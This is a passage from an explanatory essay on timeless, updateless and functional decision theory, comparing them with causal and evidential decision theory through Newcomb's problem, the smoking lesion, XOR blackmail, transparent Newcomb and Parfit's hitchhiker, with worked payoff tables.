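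Yudkowsky tells his readers that serious physicists take the idea seriously but that it is neither proven nor standard. Philosophers have questioned it too. In *The End of Time?*, a long review of Barbour's book, Butterfield (2001) says Barbour proposes to solve a problem in quantum gravity "by saying that there is no time!" Another critique, *From Timeless Physical Theories to Timelessness*, objects that Barbour never explains what features a world would need to have time, which makes his claim that ours has none doubtful. A decision theory that depended on Barbour's physics would be subject to the same doubts.

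The posts are connected to TDT by an argument in *Timeless Physics* that Yudkowsky presents as his own rather than Barbour's. He recalls working it out while developing his then-unpublished decision theory, and thinks this was before he read Barbour. The argument takes the point about change that he later made with the broken egg and applies it to the future. Nobody has ever found a lamp off at exactly 7:02 and later found it on at that same 7:02. Someone who remembers to pay her credit card bill may feel that she has changed the future, because she no longer pictures an interest charge tomorrow. But only her forecast has changed, and when tomorrow comes she will see only one outcome. This argument doesn't use quantum mechanics, and people who believe that time really flows can accept it.

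The forum's wiki makes the connection look closer than it is. Its entry on TDT lists "Timeless Causality", "Timeless Control" and a third post from the same series, "Timeless Identity", among the posts about the decision theory. According to the entry's edit history, a forum user added them to the list some fifteen years after Yudkowsky wrote them, so the list is poor evidence that he built the theory on the physics.

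### Choosing in a fixed future

The last section of the 2010 paper, "Change and Determination: A Timeless View of Choice", does discuss physics. According to relativity, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about which distant events are happening now, and none is more right than the others. Many physicists and philosophers conclude that past, present and future events are all equally real parts of one four-dimensional whole, known as the block universe. Yudkowsky calls it a "timeless crystal". This idea is less radical than Barbour's, since time is still one of the block's dimensions and clocks still measure real durations.

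Yudkowsky argues that a fixed future is compatible with choice, because people's choices partly determine that future. He is responding to an old worry that if Wednesday's choice is already part of the block universe, there is no point in thinking about it on Wednesday. The choice depends on that thinking, which is also part of the block.

*Timeless Control* traces the worry to the mistake of imagining a second timeline, on which somebody finished writing the whole block before you began to think. For example, at 7:00 you are trying to decide whether to turn on a light bulb, but you imagine that something called the Determinator settled the matter at 6:00, or at the dawn of time. There is no such second timeline. Cause and effect are relations between parts of the block, and one of them runs from your decision to the light at 7:02. A forum summary of the post explains that we throw away time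 but keep causality, and with it the concepts "control" and "decide".

The same mistake can lose Fiona money in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she usually follows FDT but this time reasons that everything is already settled, so she may as well take both boxes. This fatalistic reasoning would still be a way of deciding, and a worse one than FDT, because the predictor would very probably have foreseen it and left box B empty.

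Some philosophers will find this answer too weak, because they hold that a choice is free only if the agent could have chosen otherwise given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Yudkowsky's argument shows that deliberation affects what happens, but not that Fiona is free in this stronger sense. However, the objection applies equally to Carl, the CDT agent, whose procedure is also fixed, so it is a reason to doubt that deterministic agents ever choose freely rather than a reason to prefer CDT to TDT.

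### Newcomb's problem under different views of time

If TDT or FDT depended on a view of time, changing the view should change the advice. Newcomb's problem makes a simple test.

First suppose that time flows and that the future does not exist yet. On Tuesday, there is no fact about what Fiona will choose on Wednesday. But the predictor needs only a good model of how Fiona decides. If the model is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is still worth $990,000 on average, and two-boxing $11,000.

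In a block universe, Fiona's choice and the predictor's forecast are both permanent parts of the block. Fiona does not know which choice the block contains, so she still has to work out which one is best. The diagram has the same arrows and gives the same two figures.

If the world is indeterministic, Wednesday's choice does not follow from Tuesday's physical state even in principle, but the predictor can still be right 99% of the time. Chance could cause the other 1% in two ways. It could interfere with the predictor's modelling, which again gives average payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Or the model could be perfect, while random events in Fiona's brain make her hand do the opposite of what she decided 1% of the time. In that case, if she decides on one box, box B is certainly full. She gets $1,000,000 99% of the time and $1,001,000 if her hand slips, for an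 average of $1,000,010. If she decides on two boxes, box B is certainly empty. She gets $1,000 99% of the time and nothing if her hand slips, for an average of $990.

| View of the world | Fiona's value for "one box" | Fiona's value for "two boxes" | Fiona takes | Carl takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time flows and the future is open | $990,000 | $11,000 | Box B only | Both boxes |
| Block universe | $990,000 | $11,000 | Box B only | Both boxes |
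| Chance affects the predictor's model | $990,000 | $11,000 | Box B only | Both boxes |
| Chance affects Fiona's hand | $1,000,010 | $990 | Box B only* | Both boxes* |

*These are the decisions. In 1% of cases, the hand does the opposite.

Accepting the block universe would not change Carl's advice either. He would still take both boxes, because his act does not cause the contents of box B.

The theory does assume that an agent's choices come from something like a procedure. If Fiona's choices followed no rule, there would be no decision function to model. A predictor who was still right 99% of the time would have to rely on something else, such as eye colour, and FDT would then recommend taking both boxes. People who think that human choices don't come from anything like a procedure therefore have a reason to doubt that TDT applies to humans. Their disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how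 minds work and doesn't depend on any view of time.

### "Timeless" and "updateless"

A TDT agent updates its beliefs on everything it has observed, then works out which output of its computation would be best. People often explain the name by saying that the agent does whatever it would have committed itself to doing at the beginning of time, but this is closer to a description of UDT, which judges plans by the agent's beliefs before any observation. The wiki entry calls updating on observations TDT's fundamental mistake and considers UDT clearly superior in some cases because it doesn't update.

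"Timeless" therefore describes the node on which the agent intervenes, while "updateless" describes the beliefs it uses to compare the results. An agent could have either feature without the other.

Even for UDT, the beginning of time is only a figure of speech. The agent doesn't need to have existed then or promised anything. None of these theories requires precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance. If Fiona had never heard of Newcomb's problem before Wednesday morning, she could still take one box for the usual reason, as long as the predictor had modeled her well enough to work out how she would respond to an unfamiliar problem.

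The two theories are easy to confuse because both originated on LessWrong, where people later used "timeless decision theories" loosely for the whole family. Dai's August 2009 post did not yet use the term "updateless decision theory", according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, so it could not have prevented this confusion.

### Deadlines, order and delay

A timeless agent can care about when things happen as much as any other agent does, though the name can also be read to mean that it ignores timing. The output node is the only part of the diagram that lacks a date; everything else can have one.

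Deadlines matter because running a computation takes time, even though its output has no date. If Fiona's train leaves at nine, a seat-choosing method that takes until ten is a bad one, and FDT gives her no reason to use it.

Delay can also change Fiona's decision. Suppose that box A pays out at once, while box B may hold a cheque for $1,000,000 that nobody can cash for 30 years. If Fiona discounts future money at 5% a year, the cheque is worth about $231,000 to her today. One-boxing is then worth about $229,000 and two-boxing about $3,300, so she takes one box. If the wait is 150 years, and she discounts money for her descendants at the same rate, the cheque is worth about $663 today. One-boxing is then worth about $657 and two-boxing about $1,007, so she takes both boxes.

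The order of events can also change her decision. Suppose the predictor tossed a coin on Monday to decide whether to fill box B, and only started to study Fiona on Tuesday. The contents of the box do not depend on the predictor's model of her, however accurate it is. The box is 50% likely to be full whatever Fiona decides, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, and she takes both boxes.

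In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares says he thinks his decision procedure can control what happens after each of its instantiations, meaning each place where something runs it, though he does not think that he personally can control the past. In the standard problem, the predictor's model is one such instantiation, and the predictor fills the box after consulting it. In the coin-toss version, the box was filled or left empty before anything the predictor did could depend on Fiona's procedure.

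Soares adds that only a small part of a person needs to be in the model. He imagines a weaker predictor, Omicron, who cannot work out what you would draw but can easily work out whether you would one-box. Omicron has no copy of your full self, but may well have run the part of you that decides simple, abstract problems, and the money in the box depends only on what that part decides.

### Why the successor is called "functional"

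The recorded reasons for the newer name are mostly reasons not to call the theory "updateless". In the forum discussion *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, Rob Bensinger, who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, says that, as he understands it, "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on and people had already used it for several very different things. Some also took it to include a view about anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists and is making observations. They held that subjective expectations make no sense and that only decisions matter. A separate name for the core idea, choosing by imagining different outputs of a fixed decision function, would let people assess it without that view.

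Soares also gives Dai's disagreement with the paper's causal approach as a reason for not calling the theory "UDT". The name would have attached Dai's term to a method he didn't favour.

None of these reasons mentions Barbour or the confusion with physics, and none explains the word "functional". The word probably refers to the agent's decision function, since the theory is about that function's output. The new name is also ambiguous. According to Bensinger, it was meant to cover the whole family of theories like UDT, but some people have started using it only for the members that most resemble CDT.

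## Are they evidential decision theory under another name?

FDT is easily mistaken for EDT with some talk of algorithms added. EDT and FDT agents often do the same thing, and a causal decision theorist will object to both. Both agents cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma and take one box in Newcomb's problem, where they also calculate with the same figures. When either agent imagines acting differently, she also imagines a difference in something her act does not cause, such as the contents of box B.

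Short summaries make the two theories sound even more alike. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critical essay, says that EDT tells you to take the act that leaves you expecting the most utility, while FDT tells you to take the act for which you would expect the most utility if your algorithm produced it. Both summaries are fair, but a reader who sees "expect" in both may well think that FDT, like EDT, favors the act that would be the best news.

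In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes the theories by which non-causal correlations they treat as relevant: none for CDT, all for EDT, and only those that come from subjunctive dependence for FDT. The correlation in Newcomb's problem comes from subjunctive dependence, so to tell EDT and FDT apart we need a case where the correlation has a different source.

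Even critics of EDT accept that one-boxing doesn't make FDT a version of it. David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news", and used Newcomb's problem as his example. The more recent paper *EDT and the Ostrich* defends Lewis's complaint but rejects his example. Its reason is that FDT agents also take one box, and any flaw in FDT does not come from avoiding bad news.

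### The smoking lesion

The traditional test is the smoking lesion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In an imaginary world, some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get lung cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares assume she values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

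Eve, their character who follows EDT, does not smoke. In their version, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, so if Eve learned that she had smoked, she would infer that she had the lesion and a 99% chance of cancer. She therefore values smoking at $11,000 and abstaining at $990,000. The figures are the same in Newcomb's problem because it has the same table of probabilities with different labels.

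Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, smokes. The lesion has no model of how she decides, so her diagram has no arrow from the output of her decision function to the lesion or the cancer. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, she uses that 50% whether she imagines smoking or abstaining, so smoking is worth $501,000 and abstaining $500,000. Carl, who follows causal decision theory, also smokes, because his act does not cause cancer.

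In 1978, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent has to treat the two problems alike, either taking both boxes and smoking or taking one box and abstaining. Fiona takes one box and smokes, so Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that the problems differ in a way that matters. They use a test from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, which is to consider what a CDT agent would bind himself to do.

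Suppose someone offers Carl a binding contract to take only box B, which takes effect before the predictor makes her forecast. He expects $11,000 without the contract and $990,000 with it, so he would pay up to $979,000 to sign. Now suppose someone offers him a binding contract not to smoke, which takes effect before any cancer develops. He would turn it down even if it were free, because he would lose the pleasure of smoking and his chance of cancer would stay the same.

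Carl is not biased in favour of one-boxing, so his different answers are good evidence that the problems are not equivalent. But the test doesn't show that Carl should take one box if he never signed anything. A causal decision theorist can say that he should bind himself when he can, and take both boxes if he missed the chance.

Evidentialists have their own way of separating the act from the lesion. According to the "tickle defence", developed by Ellery Eells, the lesion can make Eve smoke only by making her want to, and she can notice this desire (the "tickle") before she decides. Once she has noticed it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so her chance of cancer is the same either way and she may as well smoke.

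The tickle defence answers the smoking lesion objection to EDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it also leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If Eve already knows everything about herself that the predictor used, her act gives her no further evidence about box B. Evidentialists who rely on this defence therefore give up the one-boxing that made EDT look like FDT.

Eells also objected that the smoking lesion requires people to be ignorant of their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and their full model shows how strange this is. Fiona values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't, but she cannot tell which preferences she has, so she doesn't know which of two decision functions she is running. If she has the lesion, she still concludes that smoking is better, but only by *p* × $1,000, where *p* is the probability she assigns to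 having it, because the output she is choosing controls her act only if the lesion is there.

The problem is unfair to Eve in another way. If everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. Her probabilities are correct only if other people decide differently from her and she doesn't know this. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. The problem is still a simple way to explain how EDT and FDT differ, but it is weak evidence that EDT is wrong.

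### The cosmic ray

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer cases in which the agent knows what she wants. In one, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up.

Suppose Eve is almost certain that she will take the $1. If she then learned that she had taken the $100, the most likely explanation would be a cosmic ray. So she values taking the $100 at $100 − $1,000, or −$900, and takes the $1. Her expectation comes true, but only because she acted on it. If she had been almost certain that she would take the $100, taking the $1 would have suggested a cosmic ray, and she would have taken the $100.

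Eve makes this mistake only if she has a very extreme view of herself. If the chance of a cosmic ray is one in a million, she takes the $1 only if she thinks the chance of her taking the $100 of her own accord is below about nine in a million. An evidentialist can reasonably reply that nobody sensible would start with that belief. But if Eve does, following EDT won't correct it, because she has to consider the ray whenever she considers taking the $100.

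Carl and Fiona avoid this problem because neither of their interventions changes the chance of a cosmic ray. Both take the $100, whatever they expected to do. Soares and Fallenstein had already used a similar case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) to argue that EDT confuses the possible causes of an action with its consequences.

### XOR blackmail

XOR blackmail is a better test because Eve can know exactly what she wants and how she decides. (XOR is short for "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two statements is true.) An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what the agent would do if she received a certain letter. In the letter, the predictor explains that she sends it only if exactly one of the following holds:

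- There are no termites, and the agent will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

The agent receives the letter. Should she pay?

Suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and that there are 10,000 households of agents who would pay and another 10,000 of agents who would refuse.

| | Agents who would pay | Agents who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
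| 100 houses with termites | No letter; each loses $1,000,000 | A letter; each loses $1,000,000 |
| 9,900 houses without termites | A letter; each loses $1,000 | No letter; nobody loses anything |
| Average loss | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Paying has no effect on the termites, and agents who would pay send the predictor $1,000 in 99% of cases. Refusing is therefore better by $990 on average.

Eve pays anyway. Once she has the letter, she reasons that if she pays, there are no termites and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so it is the correct choice under EDT. Her reasoning about the evidence is correct, since everyone who pays after receiving the letter has a sound house, but she received the letter because she is someone who would pay.

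Fiona refuses to pay. In her diagram, the output of her decision function on seeing the letter affects whether the predictor sends one, but not whether she has termites. Her average loss is $10,990 if that output is to pay and $10,000 if it is to refuse. Carl also refuses, because paying would not get rid of any termites.

An earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein makes EDT look considerably worse. A share-trading AI system thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system sends it a similar message and asks for $100 million. An EDT system pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. A system that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

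The result also doesn't require a perfect predictor. Suppose that, in the termite case, the predictor's forecasts are wrong 1% of the time and she sends letters according to them. If Eve receives a letter, she expects to lose about $1,100 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses, so she still pays. But before any letter arrives, the average loss is $10,980 for someone who would pay and $10,000 for someone who would refuse.

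### Why self-knowledge doesn't help Eve

The tickle defence works in the smoking lesion because Eve's desires connect the lesion to her act. Once she knows her desires, her act gives her no more evidence about the lesion. In XOR blackmail, her desires have nothing to do with the termites, so before any letter arrives, learning that she would pay is no evidence about whether her house has them. The letter creates the connection because it rules out paying with termites and refusing without them, and it does so even if Eve knows everything about her desires.

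Yudkowsky and Soares add that ratification doesn't help either. Ratification means asking whether an option still looks best assuming you have chosen it. If Eve expects to pay and then reconsiders, refusing would still mean that she has termites, so she would again choose to pay. The only way to stop her is to make her certain that she will not pay, so that EDT no longer allows her to consider paying. But someone would first have to work out that refusing is the right choice, which a decision theory is supposed to do for her, and then persuade her that she will refuse.

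An evidentialist can accept all of this and still defend paying. Eve has the letter, and among people who have one, those who pay lose $1,000 each while those who refuse lose $1,000,000 each. This resembles the well-known "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" argument for one-boxing. But paying looks better only if you leave out the people without letters, and refusing looks better when you count everyone. Counting only people with letters compares 9,900 households without termites to 100 households with them. *EDT and the Ostrich* also argues, using a different case, that this defence of EDT is flawed.

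Another reply is to apply EDT to policies. A policy is a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation, and Eve could choose one using the beliefs she had before the letter arrived. Her expected loss is $10,990 given a policy of paying and $10,000 given a policy of refusing, so she refuses. To stick to this policy, however, she has to ignore the letter's evidence when deciding whether to pay. This makes EDT much more like UDT, which also judges plans by earlier beliefs.

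Applying EDT to policies does not turn it into FDT. In the smoking lesion there is nothing to observe, so a policy is the same as an act. If people with the lesion are more likely to adopt a policy of smoking, adopting that policy is still evidence to Eve that she has the lesion. She still needs the tickle defence to justify smoking.

### An evidential version of FDT

The claim that FDT is a kind of EDT has a more serious version. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a form of FDT in which the agent conditions on the output of her decision function. Writing *M* for her model of the world, *x* for what she has observed and *V* for the value of the outcome, she chooses the act *a* that maximizes

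$$\mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{FDT}(M,x)=a\big)$$

This is the value she expects, assuming her function yields *a* given that model and those observations. Standard FDT uses the *do* operator here. An EDT agent conditions on her observations and on "I do *a*", which is a statement about her body.

In the cosmic ray case, the act of taking the $100 can be evidence of a ray, because a ray can change what Eve's body does. But a ray does not change the output of her decision function, so an output of "$100" is not evidence of a ray. An agent who uses the evidential version of FDT therefore takes the $100.

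She also agrees with Fiona in the other cases, as long as she uses Fiona's diagrams. In those diagrams, no arrow points to the output of the decision function. If nothing in a model influences a variable, conditioning on it gives the same probabilities as setting it by hand. So she takes one box, smokes, and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, where she treats the letter as an input to her function without first using it to update her beliefs about termites.

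*Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post about how to make the theory more precise, distinguishes two choices that a designer has to make. She has to decide whether the agent should condition on the output or intervene on it, and whether the agent should set aside observations that depend on the output. Together, these choices give four theories:

| | The agent keeps all her observations | The agent sets aside observations that depend on her output |
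|---|---|---|
| **She conditions on the output** | EDT | Evidential FDT |
| **She intervenes on the output** | A theory much like TDT | Standard FDT |

(The post describes the top left entry as "just EDT", which is right as long as nothing like a cosmic ray can separate the output from the act.)

Only the EDT agent pays in XOR blackmail. An agent who intervenes on the output of her decision procedure doesn't change the probability of termites, so she sees no reason to pay. An agent who doesn't condition on the letter compares an expected loss of $10,990 under a policy of paying with $10,000 under a policy of refusing, and refuses. Standard FDT therefore differs from EDT in two ways, either of which is enough to avoid this mistake.

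Forum discussions of TDT already distinguished causal and evidential versions, and people who work on these theories still disagree about which is better. Dai finds conditioning simpler and more elegant, and he knows of no compelling argument for using causal-style diagrams. Soares favours the diagrams but tried to make the formal definition in the 2017 paper broad enough to allow Dai's approach. *Operationalizing FDT* leaves the choice between the two versions of FDT open.

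The post describes a case that might separate them from evidential decision theory. Suppose that very early in your life, before you had thought about decision theory, you found a proof that you will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. You also find that whether you die soon does not depend, even logically, on whether you burn the money. If you keep the proof in mind and condition on burning the money, you conclude that you will live, so you burn it. If you intervene on your decision, your chance of dying soon stays the same, so you keep your $10.

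An evidentialist could try to avoid burning the money by judging plans from a standpoint where you did not yet know the proof. But that standpoint is hard to define. You have known the proof since before you had a decision theory, and the proof is about logic, so it was already valid before you found it.

### What each version still needs

An agent that intervenes on the output of a decision function needs to know which facts depend on that output, and there is still no general method for finding out. Conditioning on the output requires only probabilities, but those are hard to define. MacAskill notes an argument that no ordinary probability function can supply them, because such a function assigns probability one to every logical truth. If Fiona's function yields "one box", then "Fiona's function yields 'two boxes'" has probability zero, and conditioning on it with the usual formula would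 require dividing by zero.

Researchers have partly solved this problem with logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or refuting them. *Operationalizing FDT* suggests that an agent could go back to an earlier stage of this process, when she did not yet know her function's output. The conditional probabilities currently available from logical induction are closer to EDT's approach than to FDT's. An agent who uses them behaves more like an FDT agent in some problems, but not in general.

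Both versions of FDT also share one of EDT's problems, which appears in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put a volunteer to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and at the second waking she does not remember the first. On one common view, she should think on waking that tails is twice as likely as heads, because tails involves twice as many wakings.

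Suppose that each time she wakes, she can bet $3 on tails to win $1. Because she reasons the same way every time, an EDT or FDT agent treats her decision as settling both bets if the coin landed tails. If she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, she values betting at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, a gain of about $0.33, so she bets. But she will win $2 half the time and lose $3 the other half, for an average loss of $0.50. She has counted the second waking twice, once in the probability of tails and again in her winnings. *Operationalizing FDT* suggests correcting this by changing how she updates on being awake, but its proposed fix also has odd consequences. A CDT agent with the same probabilities counts only the current bet, values it at 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $3, a loss of about $0.33, and declines.

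Some people think asking whether FDT is really EDT or CDT is the wrong way to compare them. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, as saying that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". He thinks much of the disagreement is about what questions decision theory should answer and what words like "right" mean. Sylvester Kollin titled a 2022 forum post *FDT is not directly comparable to CDT and EDT*. MacAskill notes that, strictly speaking, FDT assesses the outputs of algorithms, whereas CDT assesses acts.

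The claim that FDT is EDT is partly right. A theory of outputs can use either conditioning or intervention, just as a theory of acts can, and whether the best version of FDT will use conditioning is still debated. But anyone who concludes that FDT therefore recommends abstaining in the smoking lesion, or paying in XOR blackmail, is misreading it.

### Is FDT a form of causal decision theory?

People also make the opposite claim, that FDT is CDT with the intervention moved from the act to the decision function. This is closer to how the 2017 paper describes FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT a "cousin" of CDT and say that subjunctive dependence has the same role in FDT as causal dependence has in CDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of FDT, also introduces it by comparing it to CDT.

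Besides moving the intervention, functional decision theory changes how an agent responds to an observation. Carl updates his beliefs on it, while Fiona changes which variable she sets. When a letter arrives, for example, she sets "what my function yields if there is a letter" instead of "what my function yields if there is no letter". If Carl has termites and has refused to pay in XOR blackmail, he will say that paying would have left him with a letter, termites and $1,000 less. As in Newcomb's problem, he has to imagine a perfect predictor making a mistake. Fiona will say that if she were going to pay, the predictor would not have sent her a letter.

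Carl and Fiona also act differently in a version of Death in Damascus in which fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Fiona knows that Death will find her in either city, so she stays in Damascus and saves the money. Carl prefers whichever city he doesn't expect to be in. Under one proposal, equilibrium CDT, he adjusts his expectations until neither city looks better, which happens when he thinks he is 50.05% likely to stay. He therefore still wastes the $1,000 almost half the time.

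*Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* tries to turn CDT into FDT by changing what Carl chooses. If he correctly works out what would happen for each probability of fleeing, he too stays in Damascus. In a variant called Average Death, he has to choose the probability itself to match FDT. CDT can reach FDT's answers in these cases, but only if Carl stops taking his expectations about his own choice as given when he compares his options.

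## Do they tell an agent to ignore what it can see?

Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Fiona, who follows FDT, sees $1,000 in box A and a million dollars in box B, and she takes only box B. She believes that box B is full, and she is deciding what to do now. Some readers wrongly conclude that FDT agents don't believe what they see, and others that FDT is about what kind of character to have rather than what to do with money in plain view.

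### Two full boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares take the transparent version from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher. The predictor is again right 99% of the time. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

Carl (CDT) and Eve (EDT) would take both boxes. They update on seeing the money, so each compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for box B alone. The predictor can foresee this, so they almost always find box B empty.

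Fiona is as sure as they would be that the money is there, and if offered a side bet, she would bet that the box is full. But when she compares her options, she uses the observation as she used the letter in XOR blackmail, to choose which node of her diagram to set. One node stands for what her decision function outputs when she sees a full box, and another for what it outputs when she sees an empty one. Here she sets the "full box" node. An arrow runs from that node to the prediction, because the predictor considered what Fiona would do on seeing a full box.

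To value one-boxing, Fiona sets the "full box" node to "one box". There is a 99% chance that the predictor foresees this and fills box B, which gives Fiona $1,000,000. There is a 1% chance that the predictor gets it wrong and leaves the box empty. Fiona would then see an empty box, so the other node would control her act, and she would take both boxes for $1,000. The total is $990,010. If she sets the node to "both boxes", there is a 1% chance that the predictor fills box B by mistake and Fiona gets $1,001,000, and a 99% chance that she finds it empty and gets $1,000. The total is $11,000. (The paper misprints this second sum. Its first term should be $10,010, to which the empty box adds $990.)

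The same arithmetic gives a figure for every plan she could have.

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take box B only | Take box B only | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take box B only | $10,010 |

Fiona acts according to the top row. An agent who ignored what she saw would do the same thing whether the box was full or empty, so she could get at most $990,000 on average. Seeing the box is worth an average of $10 more to Fiona, because she can take the $1,000 when the predictor has mistakenly left it empty.

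Eve is the one who would rather not look. If she wears a blindfold, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. If she can see, she expects to take both boxes and get $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold, as long as the predictor foresees whether she will wear it.

The misreading is still understandable. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agent may have to picture box B as empty although she "can clearly see that it is full". But she pictures this only as a hypothetical. When Fiona asks what would be true if she took both boxes, she concludes that she would probably be looking at an empty box. She doesn't infer that the box in front of her is empty.

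William MacAskill gives a more careful version of the worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Abram Demski, who works on these theories, had told him that FDT is supposed to do well as judged by the beliefs an agent holds before the problem begins. MacAskill imagines someone who thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Her earlier beliefs favored avocado, so he thinks FDT would have her order avocado.

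A reply under the essay points out that a plan can depend on what she learns. Suppose she was 70% sure that she would prefer avocado. Her favourite sandwich is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 6. By her earlier beliefs, the plan "avocado whatever happens" is worth 8.8, and "whichever I turn out to like" is worth 10. So FDT recommends the hummus when she learns that she prefers it. In most decisions, choosing the best plan in advance leads to the same action as updating on the evidence and then choosing. The two methods differ when what the agent sees depends on how she would respond to it.

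### Parfit's hitchhiker

An older puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. Nobody can make her pay once she arrives, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she reaches the city, should she pay?

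Carl and Eve would not pay, since they are already safe and paying would only lose them $1,000. They know this about themselves in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them to die. Fiona pays. She knows she is safe, just as she knows box B is full, but in the hypothetical where she doesn't pay, the driver has probably left her behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this "precisely equivalent" to taking one box in the transparent Newcomb problem, and the payoffs bear them out.

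| Transparent Newcomb problem | Payoff | Parfit's hitchhiker | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a full box, takes box B only | $1,000,000 | Reaches the city, pays | −$1,000 |
| Sees a full box, takes both | $1,001,000 | Reaches the city, doesn't pay | $0 |
| Sees an empty box, takes both | $1,000 | Dies in the desert | −$1,000,000 |

Each payoff on the right is $1,001,000 lower than the one on the left. On average, someone who would pay loses $10,990 and someone who wouldn't pay loses $990,000. The gap is $979,010, the same as on the left, where the averages are $990,010 and $11,000.

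Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this is because the two stories are worded differently. The box story makes the leftover money vivid, while the driver story makes death vivid and also makes failing to pay a betrayal of someone who saved your life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

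However, the moral difference also makes the hitchhiker problem weaker evidence for FDT. The dollars in these problems stand for everything the agent cares about, including gratitude and keeping her word. If she would pay because she would feel terrible otherwise, paying leaves her less than $1,000 worse off by that measure, and CDT may recommend paying too. Only someone who would pay without such feelings agrees with FDT.

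### Does TDT give the same advice?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) may not tell an agent to ignore what she sees. A TDT agent first updates on what she observes, and her choice then depends on how she uses the observation. Suppose she sees $1,000,000 in box B in the transparent Newcomb problem. If she treats box B as full in every option she considers, she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. For the same reason, she refuses to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker once she has reached town. If she instead recomputes everything that depends on her output, including the contents of the box she is looking at, she finds that box B would be empty if she took both, so she takes only box B.

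Sources point to different answers about whether TDT gives the same advice as FDT when the agent can see into the boxes, so it is unsafe to assume that it does. The LessWrong wiki criticizes TDT for updating, and *Operationalizing FDT* describes a theory much like TDT. Both descriptions fit an agent who takes both boxes. But Yudkowsky and Soares list the 2010 paper among the forerunners of FDT and mention no disagreement about observations.

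Even the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares print for Fiona's choice in this problem is confusing. It includes the condition that she observes a full box, while their general formula for FDT does not. Anyone who applied the condition literally would conclude that Fiona takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares leave it out of their calculation and include the cases in which she finds the box empty.

### An act or a character?

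The 2017 paper's wording better supports the second misreading. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is advantageous to be "the kind of agent" that makes certain decisions, and that FDT agents can adopt the best predisposition on the fly. MacAskill could not tell from the paper whether FDT is meant to assess acts, agents, characters or decision procedures.

He compares this to chess. Checkmate is the standard for who has won, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb such as not bringing her queen out too early. In the same way, a theory can give a standard for right acts or a procedure that it is useful to follow. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that FDT is a useful procedure, while CDT and EDT are standards for acts, so that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". (This remark is his, although *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes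 it just below some words of Paul Christiano's, where readers can easily take it for Christiano's.)

The formula assigns a value to each output for the situation Fiona is in, and she then does what has the highest value, even if the wording suggests otherwise. An example based on one in the paper shows how this differs from choosing a character. Suppose a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, and Fiona now has to choose between $1 and $100. It would be most profitable to be an EDT agent, but Fiona follows FDT whichever sum she takes. Neither option gets her the million, so FDT tells her to take the $100. If someone had earlier offered her a pill that would turn her into an EDT agent, FDT would have told her to swallow it, because swallowing the pill is an act that would get her the million.

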